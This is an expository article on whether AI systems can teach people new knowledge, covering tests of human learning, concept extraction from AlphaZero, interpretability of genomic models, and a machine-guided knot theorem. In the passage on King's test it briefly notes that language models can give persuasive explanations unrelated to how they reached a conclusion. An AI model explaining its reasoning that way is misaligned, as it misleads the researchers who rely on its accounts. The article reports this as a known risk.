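# Machines Teaching Humans New Knowledge in Science and Mathematics: The Hope and the Danger

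## What counts as a machine teaching people something new

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now find results in mathematics and the natural sciences that no person had found before. People do not always learn anything from those results beyond the fact that they hold. A chemist can use a molecule proposed by a program without understanding why it works. A mathematician can accept a theorem because software has checked the proof, and be no better at proving the next one. In other cases, people have studied a machine's result, worked out the idea behind it and then used that idea without the machine. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed fairly exact tests to distinguish these cases.

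### Neural networks, language models and proof assistants

Most of these machines are neural networks, which consist of many simple units, or artificial neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to compute a number to pass on. An automatic training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, note that a typical network has millions of weights and the largest have trillions, and that nothing in the network explicitly represents a mass or a temperature the way a symbol in a physicist's equation does. Even someone who can look at every weight therefore has great trouble telling which patterns the network relies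 on.

A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to solve problems and hold conversations. It can write an explanation of its answer, unlike a network that outputs only a number or a shape. However, the explanation does not necessarily describe how the model reached the answer.

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written as code. Each step has to follow by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results, and the software rejects the proof if one step does not. Lean is the proof assistant that recent AI mathematics uses most. A successful check establishes that the formal statement follows, as long as one trusts the checker and the translation of the theorem into code. It doesn't supply a reason that anyone could carry away. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*,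 point out that a mathematician could go through such a proof line by line and learn that the result holds without learning why. (Many mathematicians, William Thurston most famously, have held that the "why" is what proofs are for.)

### Prediction, discovery and understanding

Philosophers of science long had little reason to separate discovery from understanding, because a person had to understand a subject to discover anything in it. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that machine discovery may separate the two. Prediction is a third thing that a machine can supply.

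AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's neural network, is the standard example of prediction. It takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the shape into which the protein folds, usually with high accuracy. Buijsman and Durán quote two structural biologists, Perrakis and Sixma, who note that AlphaFold will correctly give the fold of a single haemoglobin chain, even though that chain could never exist in nature by itself or without the heme group that the real protein contains. The network has learned what shapes proteins fold into, but not the energies that make them fold.

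A discovery is a new thing that people can use, such as a material, a drug or a theorem. It can be very valuable without teaching anyone anything. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one.

Scientific understanding means grasping why a result holds well enough to explain it and to reason with it in new cases. A reliable source can pass on knowledge by reporting it, but can't pass on understanding this way, because learners have to grasp the reasons themselves. Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three abilities: explaining a claim along with its assumptions and limits, challenging it and rejecting it if necessary, and keeping the skills to work without a particular AI system. They want papers to label a result "verified" and not yet "understood" if it has passed its checks but people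 lack these abilities.

The difference matters when conditions change. Buijsman and Durán describe a neural network that replaced part of a climate model and did well on tests, but became inaccurate once sea-surface temperatures rose more than 4 kelvin, beyond anything in its training data. The philosopher Kawamleh blames this on the network's failure to represent the physical process of convection. Someone who understood convection would at least have known to distrust the output at those temperatures.

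### Michie's three grades and King's test

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed grading learning machines by what they give to people as well as by how well they predict. There are three grades:

- A *weak* learner gets better at prediction as it learns from data.
- A *strong* learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as a rule that a person can read.
- An *ultra-strong* learner conveys what it has learned so that a person performs measurably better than by studying the data alone.

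Later definitions of machine learning mostly dropped the part of this scheme about humans. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) says this happened because comprehensibility, unlike accuracy, was hard to measure. The field came to favour statistical methods over symbolic ones. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts most modern machine learning in the weak grade, including AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go.

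A machine-written Lean proof doesn't fit the scale well, since Michie was thinking of rules that a program learns from data. It is probably closest to the strong grade, because every step is explicit and can be inspected, but quite possibly no person has learned anything from it.

The ultra-strong grade is the one that concerns teaching, and researchers have since turned it into a measurement. In the version that Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, use, the experimenters draw two groups at random from the same population. One group briefly studies a set of examples. The other briefly studies the machine's explanation of what it learned from those examples. The experimenters then take the material away and test both groups on new cases. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the average scores:

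Eₑₓ = τₑₓ − τₕ

Here τₑₓ is the average score after the machine's explanation and τₕ the average after self-study. If the self-study group gets 60 per cent of the new cases right and the explanation group gets 75 per cent, the effect is 15 points. An explanation that only repeats what people would have worked out from the examples has an effect of about zero, and one that confuses them has a negative effect. People no longer have the material when they take the test, so the scores measure how well they do without the machine. Muggleton and colleagues ran the first human trial in which a machine met the standard. Ai and colleagues found that explanations written by language models gave no advantage over self-study.

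Ross King, who led the project that built the "robot scientist" Adam, extends the idea from the classroom to research. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) proposes that the strongest test is whether scientists taught by an AI system can use the new knowledge to solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that were beyond them before. This is closer to what one wants to know than a score on a short quiz, but it is harder to run. A simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the scientists would have made the same progress without the AI, though King does list a controlled study of human performance as the strong form of evidence. For a result at the edge of a field, there may also be only a handful of people in the world to test.

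King also asks that the explanation be faithful to the evidence and reasoning behind the result, because language models can produce persuasive explanations that have little to do with how they reached a conclusion. How much faithfulness matters seems to depend on the field. A mathematician can learn from a correct proof regardless of how the machine found it, but a false explanation of why a network predicts that a drug will work could lead a laboratory to study the wrong mechanism for years.

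### Three roles for the machine

Michie's grades and King's test assess the learner afterwards, but they don't establish who had the idea. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) address that question in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* by sorting the ways a computer can contribute to understanding. They read the philosophy of science and asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them reach new concepts.

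To define understanding, Krenn and colleagues adopted the account of Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, in which people can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory T is intelligible to scientists, in their context, if they can "recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". Someone who thinks of a gas as molecules in motion, for example, can tell at once that heating a sealed tin will raise the pressure inside. The philosopher Carl Hempel had dismissed understanding as a psychological by-product of science. Others had tied it to one particular aid. Lord Kelvin, for example, held that understanding a thing meant being able to make a mechanical model of it. In de Regt and Dieks's account, mechanical models and pictures are tools for recognising a theory's consequences without exact calculation.

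This account is useful for judging machines for two reasons. First, it can be applied from the outside, by seeing what people can do with an idea. Second, as *Technological Understanding* (2025) stresses, intelligibility depends on the skills of the scientists who use a theory as well as on the theory itself, so standards differ between communities. A machine's result that baffles one group may be clear to another, or to the same group after some training.

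On this basis Krenn and colleagues describe three roles.

A computer acts as a *computational microscope* when it shows people something that experiments cannot yet observe. Simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein showed that the sugars attached to it serve different functions in the protein's open and closed shapes. People interpreted these results, and their conclusions changed how researchers think about such sugars in biology more widely.

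A computer serves as a *source of inspiration* when it produces a surprising result that people then explain and generalise. A computational study of ammonia at high pressure found a stable crystal of alternating NH₂ and NH₄ layers instead of the expected densely packed NH₃. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a common process in acid–base chemistry. It has since become a general principle about matter under pressure, which chemists can apply without a simulation.

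As an *agent of understanding*, the machine does the generalising itself. Krenn and colleagues say a machine has understanding if it can either recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context, or transfer its understanding to a human expert. They propose a test based on the second condition. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a referee questions teacher and student separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations across various contexts, the teacher has understanding. They also believe that a machine that truly understands something will always be able to explain it to people, however far it lies beyond current expertise. They don't prove this, and much of the later disagreement depends on whether it is true.

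In 2022, Krenn and his colleagues knew of no agent of understanding. *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2024), the National Academies' proceedings of a workshop where Krenn spoke, reports that interviews with more than 50 computational scientists had produced many examples of the other two roles but none of this one. *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents* (2025) reports that a later system, AI-Mandel, could come up with ideas in quantum physics and work them out with software tools, but did not yet interpret its results in terms of underlying principles. These assessments are becoming outdated. Heidari and Mohseni report that in October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal model, many with Lean proofs. Machines can now do much of the work of discovery, but whether they can explain what they found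 to a human expert needs separate evidence.

### The hope and the doubts

Krenn and Champion (2026) take a hopeful view in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*. They hold that whenever a machine solves a problem people couldn't, the solution must contain new ideas and tricks that people can learn, though they add that finding the physics in one of Krenn's computer-designed experiments usually takes weeks. The "must" looks too strong. When Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem, they devised the strategy and the computer checked more cases than any person could survey. But people can still learn from machine results even if some contain no new ideas. In *A panel discussion on AI for science*, the theorist Srolovitz recalls thinking AI was anti-scientific because it gave answers without understanding, but now values a large stock of trustworthy answers as hints towards a theory. *How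 should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* accepts that AI systems may someday represent parts of nature that people cannot, but still urges scientists to get as much human insight out of them as possible.

Skeptics have different concerns. The physicist Iulia Georgescu, a former enthusiast, objects that discovery is not the same as understanding and, in *Science Needs Scientists*, now expects AI to be useful in a different way than many suppose. *EurekaBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can reach scientific insights, suggests that correct solutions might even get in the way of insight. A more radical worry is that people will not be able to understand the theories themselves. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes theories that predict accurately but rest on concepts no person chose, so that scientists could not argue about them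 or know when they fail. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises the possibility of new mathematics that AI systems could pass to one another but not explain to people, in which case trying to understand it might just slow things down, though the paper prefers AI that helps formulate explicit principles. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, fear that scientists will believe they understand more than they do. Heidari and Mohseni expect that people will often still be able to follow an AI system's results, but that heavy reliance will erode their ability to challenge those results or manage without the system.

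### Four steps from machine to person

These hopes and doubts concern different steps in a four-step process. First, the machine finds something. Second, a person or the machine itself puts the finding in a form that people can learn. Third, people learn it. Fourth, they do something new without the machine.

The ammonia case completed all four steps: a computation found the layered crystal, the researchers described it as spontaneous ionisation, other chemists took up the idea, and they can now apply it to other materials without a simulation. A theorem with a Lean proof that nobody has read has completed only the first step. The fear of theories beyond human grasp is a fear that people won't get from the first step to the third. In an illusion of understanding, people fail at the third step but feel they have succeeded, and they find out, if at all, when someone attempts the fourth.

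## Reading new concepts out of a trained network

The most complete attempt to extract an idea from a machine and teach it to people comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its neural network for ideas that human chess lacks, turned them into puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions than before. Several groups have since tried to extract new knowledge from models of DNA and cells in a similar way, so far with weaker results.

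Earlier work gave some reason to expect that a network's internal activity would contain readable ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that researchers could recover many familiar human concepts from it. Unfamiliar concepts are harder to identify. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which drive its strongest play. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people lack, or they may just have dropped information that no longer matters for choosing a move.

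### How a concept becomes a vector

When AlphaZero's network processes a chess position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, which they call a concept vector. They score a position for a concept by taking the dot product v·z of the concept vector v and the activations z, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. They acknowledge that this method will miss any concept the network encodes in a more complicated way.

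The usual way to find such a vector is to collect positions that people have labelled as showing the concept. Nobody can label positions for a concept that nobody knows, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own choices instead. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible moves and replies. The search produces one line of play with the highest rating and many lines with lower ratings. If there is a reason for the choice, then something should be more present along the best line than along a poor one. For each concept they solve this problem:

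minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t up to T

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the best line, z⁻ₜ is the same list for a poor line, and T is the length of the line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Keeping that sum small pushes most entries to zero, so the vector uses only a few of the network's activations. The problem is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum.

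Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues discard pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add poor lines that branch off later in the best line, so that fewer vectors fit by accident.

Taken literally, the inequalities have a trivial solution: a vector of zeros satisfies all of them at no cost. A usable version needs the best line to win by some margin. Suppose the margin is 1, each line is one step long and the layer has only two activations. In one position the best line gives (3, 1) and the poor line (1, 2). In another, the best line gives (4, 3) and the poor line (2, 2). Subtracting the poor line from the best one in each case gives two constraints on v = (v₁, v₂):

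2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1

2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1

The vector (1, 1) satisfies both conditions, and its entries have absolute values that sum to 2. The solution with the smallest such sum is (½, 0), with a sum of ½. The first activation is higher along the best line in both positions. The second is higher in one and lower in the other, so it can't account for both choices, and the optimisation gives it a weight of zero.

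In a new position, the best line gives (5, 0) and the poor line gives (3, 4). The vector scores them 2.5 and 1.5, so the position fits the concept and can serve as an example of it, which Schut and colleagues call a prototype. The real problem has the same form, but AlphaZero's layer 19 has 16,384 activations instead of two.

### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

Most vectors found this way are useless for teaching. Some represent ideas that every strong player knows, and others apply to only one position. To find more useful vectors, Schut and colleagues first narrowed the set of positions. They took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess strength, and kept only positions where the two picked different best moves. Those positions probably involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

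They also looked for layers where AlphaZero's games produce more varied activity than grandmasters' games do. Using 17,184 positions, they counted the independent directions spanned by the activity from each set of games. In layer 19 the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games, and in layer 23 it was 6,771 and 6,544. These differences of 3 to 5 per cent are suggestive at best, but they indicate where to search.

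The *teachability* filter tests whether a concept can improve another player, here a weaker neural network. For each vector, Schut and colleagues gathered prototypes and split them at random into a training set and a test set. The student was the latest saved copy of AlphaZero that chose the same top move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions. They trained the student to match the finished program's move probabilities on the training set and then counted how often the two agreed on the test set. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

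Students learned much faster from prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. The teachability stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

Students trained on prototypes also did better on *random* positions than students trained on random positions. This suggests that prototypes are efficient training material, but also that part of their benefit comes from being instructive in general rather than from the one idea they are meant to share.

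The *novelty* filter tests whether human games already contain the concept. Schut and colleagues extracted a set of basic directions from the network's activity on human games, and another set from its activity on AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector as a weighted sum of k directions from each set:

novelty = (error using k human directions) − (error using k AlphaZero directions)

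Each error is the squared distance between the concept vector and its best reconstruction. A positive score means that the concept can be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teachability filter and 17 or 18 passed both filters.

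The score is an indirect measure of what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely play it, because the opponent avoids it or because it is too risky under time pressure. AlphaZero's games also run longer than human ones, so some of the difference might reflect the kinds of positions that come up. A high score is a reason to show the concept to an expert, who can judge whether it is new.

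### What the four grandmasters did

The published paper does not name the players, but the preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All have held world championship titles of some kind. Schut and colleagues wanted players this strong because they expected that only top players could learn ideas that go beyond what humans know about chess.

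Each player worked on three or four concepts, with a different set for each player. The study had three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles per concept, with no help.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, now with the lines that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts, again with no help.

The players received no name or description for any concept, so they had to work out from the moves what the puzzles had in common. Chess coaches often teach themes this way. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

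| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(Schut and colleagues give +6 for player 4, which would be right if the second score were 7 of 16.) Together the players went from 13 correct out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

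The puzzles give a better sense of the material than the scores do. In one, most players would attack Black's exposed king with a rook, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This is slow and lets Black organise a defence, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

In another position the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The purpose of the detour becomes clear a few moves later, when White gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works only because the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king; otherwise White would be losing.

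The players called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and one described a plan as "not natural". They found the positions hard even when they could see the solutions, and one player called an idea very nice but hard to spot.

Schut and colleagues had trouble saying what the concepts are. One concept, for example, includes both the bishop detour and a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. They describe it as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and preventive goals, which would fit a lot of good chess, and they admit that it is unclear exactly what unites the examples. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards. So the player may have learned something that neither the player nor the researchers could put into words. Chess players have plenty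 of knowledge like that, but it would be hard to pass on to someone who couldn't study the same puzzles.

### How much the scores can show

Four players is a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They report a statistically significant gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too small. If scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and stayed level on three, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be significant with that larger error, but by a much smaller margin. A rougher check is to leave out the three level concepts and compare the other ten to coin tosses. A fair coin tossed ten times comes up heads eight or more times in about one run out of 18, so eight rises against two falls isn't strong evidence by itself.

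The lack of a control group matters more. A player might learn nothing in the second phase except that the obvious attacking move is usually wrong in these puzzles. In the third phase, that player would reject the first idea that comes to mind, look for something strange, and quite possibly score higher. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level search for non-obvious ideas all the time and so should be hard to prime. That's reasonable, but the players had missed 39 of the first 52 puzzles, which left a lot of room for such a hint to help.

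The study could have separated the two explanations fairly simply by having some grandmasters study AlphaZero's lines in difficult positions unrelated to the tested concepts and then take the same test. It included roughly this kind of comparison for the student networks but not for the people. Without such a group, the results can't establish whether AlphaZero meets Michie's ultra-strong standard.

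The researchers used the same concept vectors to choose the puzzles for both the lesson and the tests. Higher scores therefore show that players got better at a type of puzzle the method produces, and it's unclear how often such positions come up in real games. The researchers rightly assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but each test had four puzzles per concept, so one hard position can change the result.

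Agreement with AlphaZero is a decent measure of success in chess because the program is so much stronger than the players. But players can be marked wrong for a different move that is nearly as good, or right for choosing AlphaZero's move for a bad reason. Schut and colleagues asked the players to write down their thinking, which helps identify bad reasons, but for privacy they don't publish the individual answers. The puzzles are public, but outsiders can't repeat the extraction on the same program because AlphaZero's code and games haven't been released.

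The grandmasters probably learned something, but it is unclear whether they learned the particular concepts or a more general lesson about giving less weight to material and switching more readily between the two sides of the board. Either would be useful to a chess player. Professional Go players changed their play after AlphaGo without anyone extracting vectors. Schut and colleagues report no later test and no tournament game in which a player used one of the ideas, so we don't know whether the gains lasted.

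### Genomic and medical models

The AlphaZero study is a small working example of what AI safety researchers call microscope AI, the proposal to study what a model has learned and let people act on it. Biology is an attractive field for trying this on a larger scale because researchers have trained large networks on DNA, proteins and cells, and these networks may have learned patterns that no one has described.

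Most of this work relies on a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

For any one input, nearly all of the weights a₁, a₂ and so on are zero. Each direction d, called a feature, is a candidate concept much like Schut and colleagues' vectors. Researchers look at the inputs on which a feature is most active and try to work out what those inputs share. This method has no counterpart to the good and bad lines of play in AlphaZero's search. A feature only has to help rebuild the activations, so it might not stand for anything that matters in biology.

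*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) distinguishes *confirmation*, which means testing whether a model contains a concept that people specified in advance, from *discovery*, which means finding a pattern that nobody specified. Sparse autoencoders can in principle be used for discovery, but most of the published successes so far are confirmations.

**Evo 2.** The best-known case is Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute, a research organisation, trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) reports features that correspond to boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, sites where regulatory proteins bind, elements of protein structure, and prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. Biologists already knew all these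 concepts, though it is impressive that a network learned them from raw sequence. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting neural networks, trained the autoencoder with Arc and validated features by matching them to established biology. This is a sensible way to show that the tool works, but it necessarily favours features that aren't new.

Angela Andersen of the Life Science Editors Foundation wrote in a review of the preprint *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the analysis had also uncovered patterns no one had annotated. Such patterns could become discoveries if someone works out what they are.

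*LAMBDA*, a prophage-detection benchmark from an outside group, found that the prophage feature responded cleanly to prophages in some genomes but gave a noisy signal or responded to the wrong regions in others. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. An ordinary classifier that used Evo 2's activations scored 0.680. So the feature does track prophages fairly generally, but a biologist who treated it as a definition of a prophage would make many mistakes.

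Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* tested whether the model's activations reflect how species are related. The researchers sampled random stretches of DNA from more than 2,400 bacterial species, averaged the activations for each species, and compared the distances between these averages with distances on the accepted evolutionary tree. Within a ten-dimensional part of the activation space, the correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.98. For groups of species left out of the fitting, it was about 0.9.

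The researchers needed the accepted evolutionary tree to find this structure, so the finding taught them about Evo 2 rather than evolution. They also found that simple statistics, such as how often each combination of up to four DNA letters occurs in a genome, predict a species' place in the ten-dimensional space with a correlation of about 0.9. Related species tend to have similar statistics, so the network may be representing something like these overall patterns, from which relatedness can mostly be inferred. People outside the company have made a similar plot of the distances using a single graphics chip, which supports the measurement but not any particular interpretation of it.

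**Alzheimer's disease.** The strongest candidate for a new finding comes from Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. The paper examines Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente that can detect Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in a blood sample. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. Goodfire's researchers had expected the model to rely mainly on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active, since earlier research had linked methylation to the disease.

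The researchers then tested the idea without the large model. They calculated seven simple measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome and kept the 11 of these 2,478 measurements that were most consistently useful. They used them to train a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that a person can read, on data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. On a separate group of 25 people the simple model scored 0.78, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy person 78 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent. Similar models scored 0.55 using only methylation and 0.54 using only estimates of which cells the DNA came from. A model that combined all three kinds of measurement scored 0.84.

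Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data), but it is too early to call it major. With only 25 people in the test group, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the simple model (0.56 to 0.95) and for methylation (0.29 to 0.79) overlap a good deal. The second group of patients was independent of the first, but the same team did the analysis, and Goodfire says validation in larger groups is still under way. It also says fragment length might reflect how the data was collected rather than the disease.

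Any laboratory can now measure fragment lengths in Alzheimer's patients without access to Pleiades, and will know which lengths to look at first. Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, hoped researchers would find surprises like this by comparing what a model relies on with what their field believes and investigating the differences. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, so the concept was not new, but the model drew attention to it in a disease where it was unfamiliar. No one yet knows why fragment length would change in Alzheimer's, so the finding is a hypothesis worth testing and not yet an explanation.

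Goodfire has also worked with the Mayo Clinic to predict which genetic variants cause disease. It has released predictions for 4.2 million variants in a form meant to be interpretable, and reports state-of-the-art accuracy. The published claims don't include a principle that a geneticist could use beyond these predictions.

**Single-cell models.** The results are more discouraging for Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in individual cells. Biologists would most like to learn about regulation from them, meaning which genes switch others on or off. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) catalogued more than 107,000 features in the two models. Between 29 and 59 per cent matched entries in databases of known biology, such as groups of genes that work together, but the study found very little about regulation.

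In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off individual features in these models, recorded how other features responded, and compared the implied effects between genes with experiments in which biologists had suppressed genes in cells. The predicted direction of change was right 56.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Kendiukhov concludes that the models encode which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes cause others to change. A biologist who read the features as causal relationships between genes would therefore form a false theory.

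The unmatched features, roughly half of the total, could in principle include new biology. They could also be noise or artefacts of the autoencoder, and cataloguing them isn't enough to tell which. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) finds the same approach more promising in models of protein sequences. It also points out that researchers using this method train the model first and look for explanations afterwards, so nothing in the training pushes the network towards the real mechanism.

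### Why this is harder outside games

When AlphaZero and a grandmaster disagree about a position, AlphaZero is nearly always right, and anyone who doubts it can play the position out. That is why Schut and colleagues could use the program's choices both to find concepts and to mark the answers. Researchers can't rely on Pleiades in the same way, because it can be accurate on one group of patients for reasons unrelated to the disease, and settling a single disagreement between the model and the textbooks might take years of laboratory work. Methods for finding out what a network relies on can also give widely different results for the same network, as Mengaldo warns, so a researcher may first have to check that the surprising concept is in the model.

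Grandmasters also had the advantage that they could read a chess position. Schut and colleagues did not have to describe a concept, because the players could pick it up from examples. Nobody can pick up a concept by looking at a few thousand letters of DNA, so in biology someone has to put it into words. The available words are mostly names for things people already know, so researchers are constantly tempted to label a feature as the nearest familiar thing.

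Some groups now have language models write the labels. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which deals with a model of protein structure, points out that the standard way of scoring these labels confuses how interpretable the feature is with how good the language model is at writing descriptions. Its procedure turns each label into a prediction that could prove false. This seems like the right approach, since a fluent label for a meaningless feature would otherwise be hard to catch.

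Researchers could still run a version of the grandmaster test in biology. They could repeat the two-group trials of Michie's standard with biologists, asking both groups to predict the results of experiments that no one has run yet. This would be slow and expensive, because the predictions would have to be scored against experimental results instead of by a system like AlphaZero. Neither Goodfire nor the single-cell studies report such a trial.

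## Patterns found by machine learning that mathematicians then explained

Learning from a neural network is easier in pure mathematics than in biology, because the data contain no measurement error and a mathematician who guesses the rule behind a pattern can try to prove it. In the early 2020s this approach led to a theorem relating two kinds of measurement on knots, and to the discovery of an oscillation in the arithmetic of elliptic curves that nobody had noticed. Both times machine learning provided little more than a hint, and people worked out what the pattern was. For the oscillation, they have so far proved only related results.

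### The signature of a knot and its geometry

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same no matter how the string is moved, as long as it isn't cut.

The signature σ(K) of a knot K is a whole number. To compute it, mathematicians stretch a surface across the knot, as a soap film spans a loop of wire, and record in a table how loops drawn on the surface wind around one another. They then use algebra to reduce the table to a list of positive and negative numbers, and the signature is the count of positives minus the count of negatives. Any surface that the knot bounds in four-dimensional space has at least |σ(K)|/2 holes.

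The hyperbolic invariants come from the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has a geometry of constant negative curvature, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Each of these knots has only one such geometry, so the volume of the space and the lengths of its closed paths are properties of the knot. Before 2021 nobody knew of a connection between these measurements and the signature.

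Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for one. The team, from DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney, computed invariants for about 2.7 million knots and trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right for 78 per cent of knots it had not seen, against a baseline of 25 per cent, and never off by more than 2. (A knot's signature is always even, so 2 is the smallest possible error.)

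They then measured how much the network's error changed when they changed each input slightly. Three inputs stood out, all describing the surface of a tube around the knot, widened until it touches itself. This surface becomes a parallelogram when cut open and laid flat. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, goes once around it. λ is a length, and μ is a complex number because its direction matters too, so the two sides give three numbers. A new network that received only these three did just as well.

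The mathematicians combined them into a quantity they called the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ·Re(μ)/|μ|²

Re means the real part. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. A straight-line fit using the slope alone also reached 78 per cent, so the slope captured everything the network had found. The signature is roughly half the slope.

*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. The stevedore knot has λ = 3.9279 and μ = 0.7237 + 1.0160i, so its slope is 3.9279 × 0.7237 / 1.556, or about 1.83, and twice its signature is 0. The more complicated knot 12a52 has a slope of −18.61, and twice its signature is −16.

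### A false conjecture and its repair

The team's first conjecture was that the gap between the two numbers is at most proportional to the volume, plus a constant:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁·vol(K) + c₂

The conjecture is false, although several large datasets supported it. The mathematicians suspected that certain braided knots might violate it, so they generated about 36,000 of them and found counterexamples.

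The companion paper explains what goes wrong. Giving three strands of a knot q full twists changes the slope by about −9q, but changes twice the signature by only about −8q. The gap between them grows with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. With an even number of strands the two changes match, so a researcher who tried only even numbers would miss the problem.

Heavy twisting also creates a very short closed path in the space around the knot. The injectivity radius, inj(K), detects such paths: it is half the length of the shortest loop outside the tube that cannot shrink to a point. Including it gives a true statement:

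|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c·vol(K)·inj(K)⁻³

Here vol(K) is the hyperbolic volume of the space around the knot, and c is a constant that works for every hyperbolic knot. If the injectivity radius halves, the permitted gap becomes eight times larger. In practice the radius is rarely very small, and the experiments suggest that c = 0.3 may be enough.

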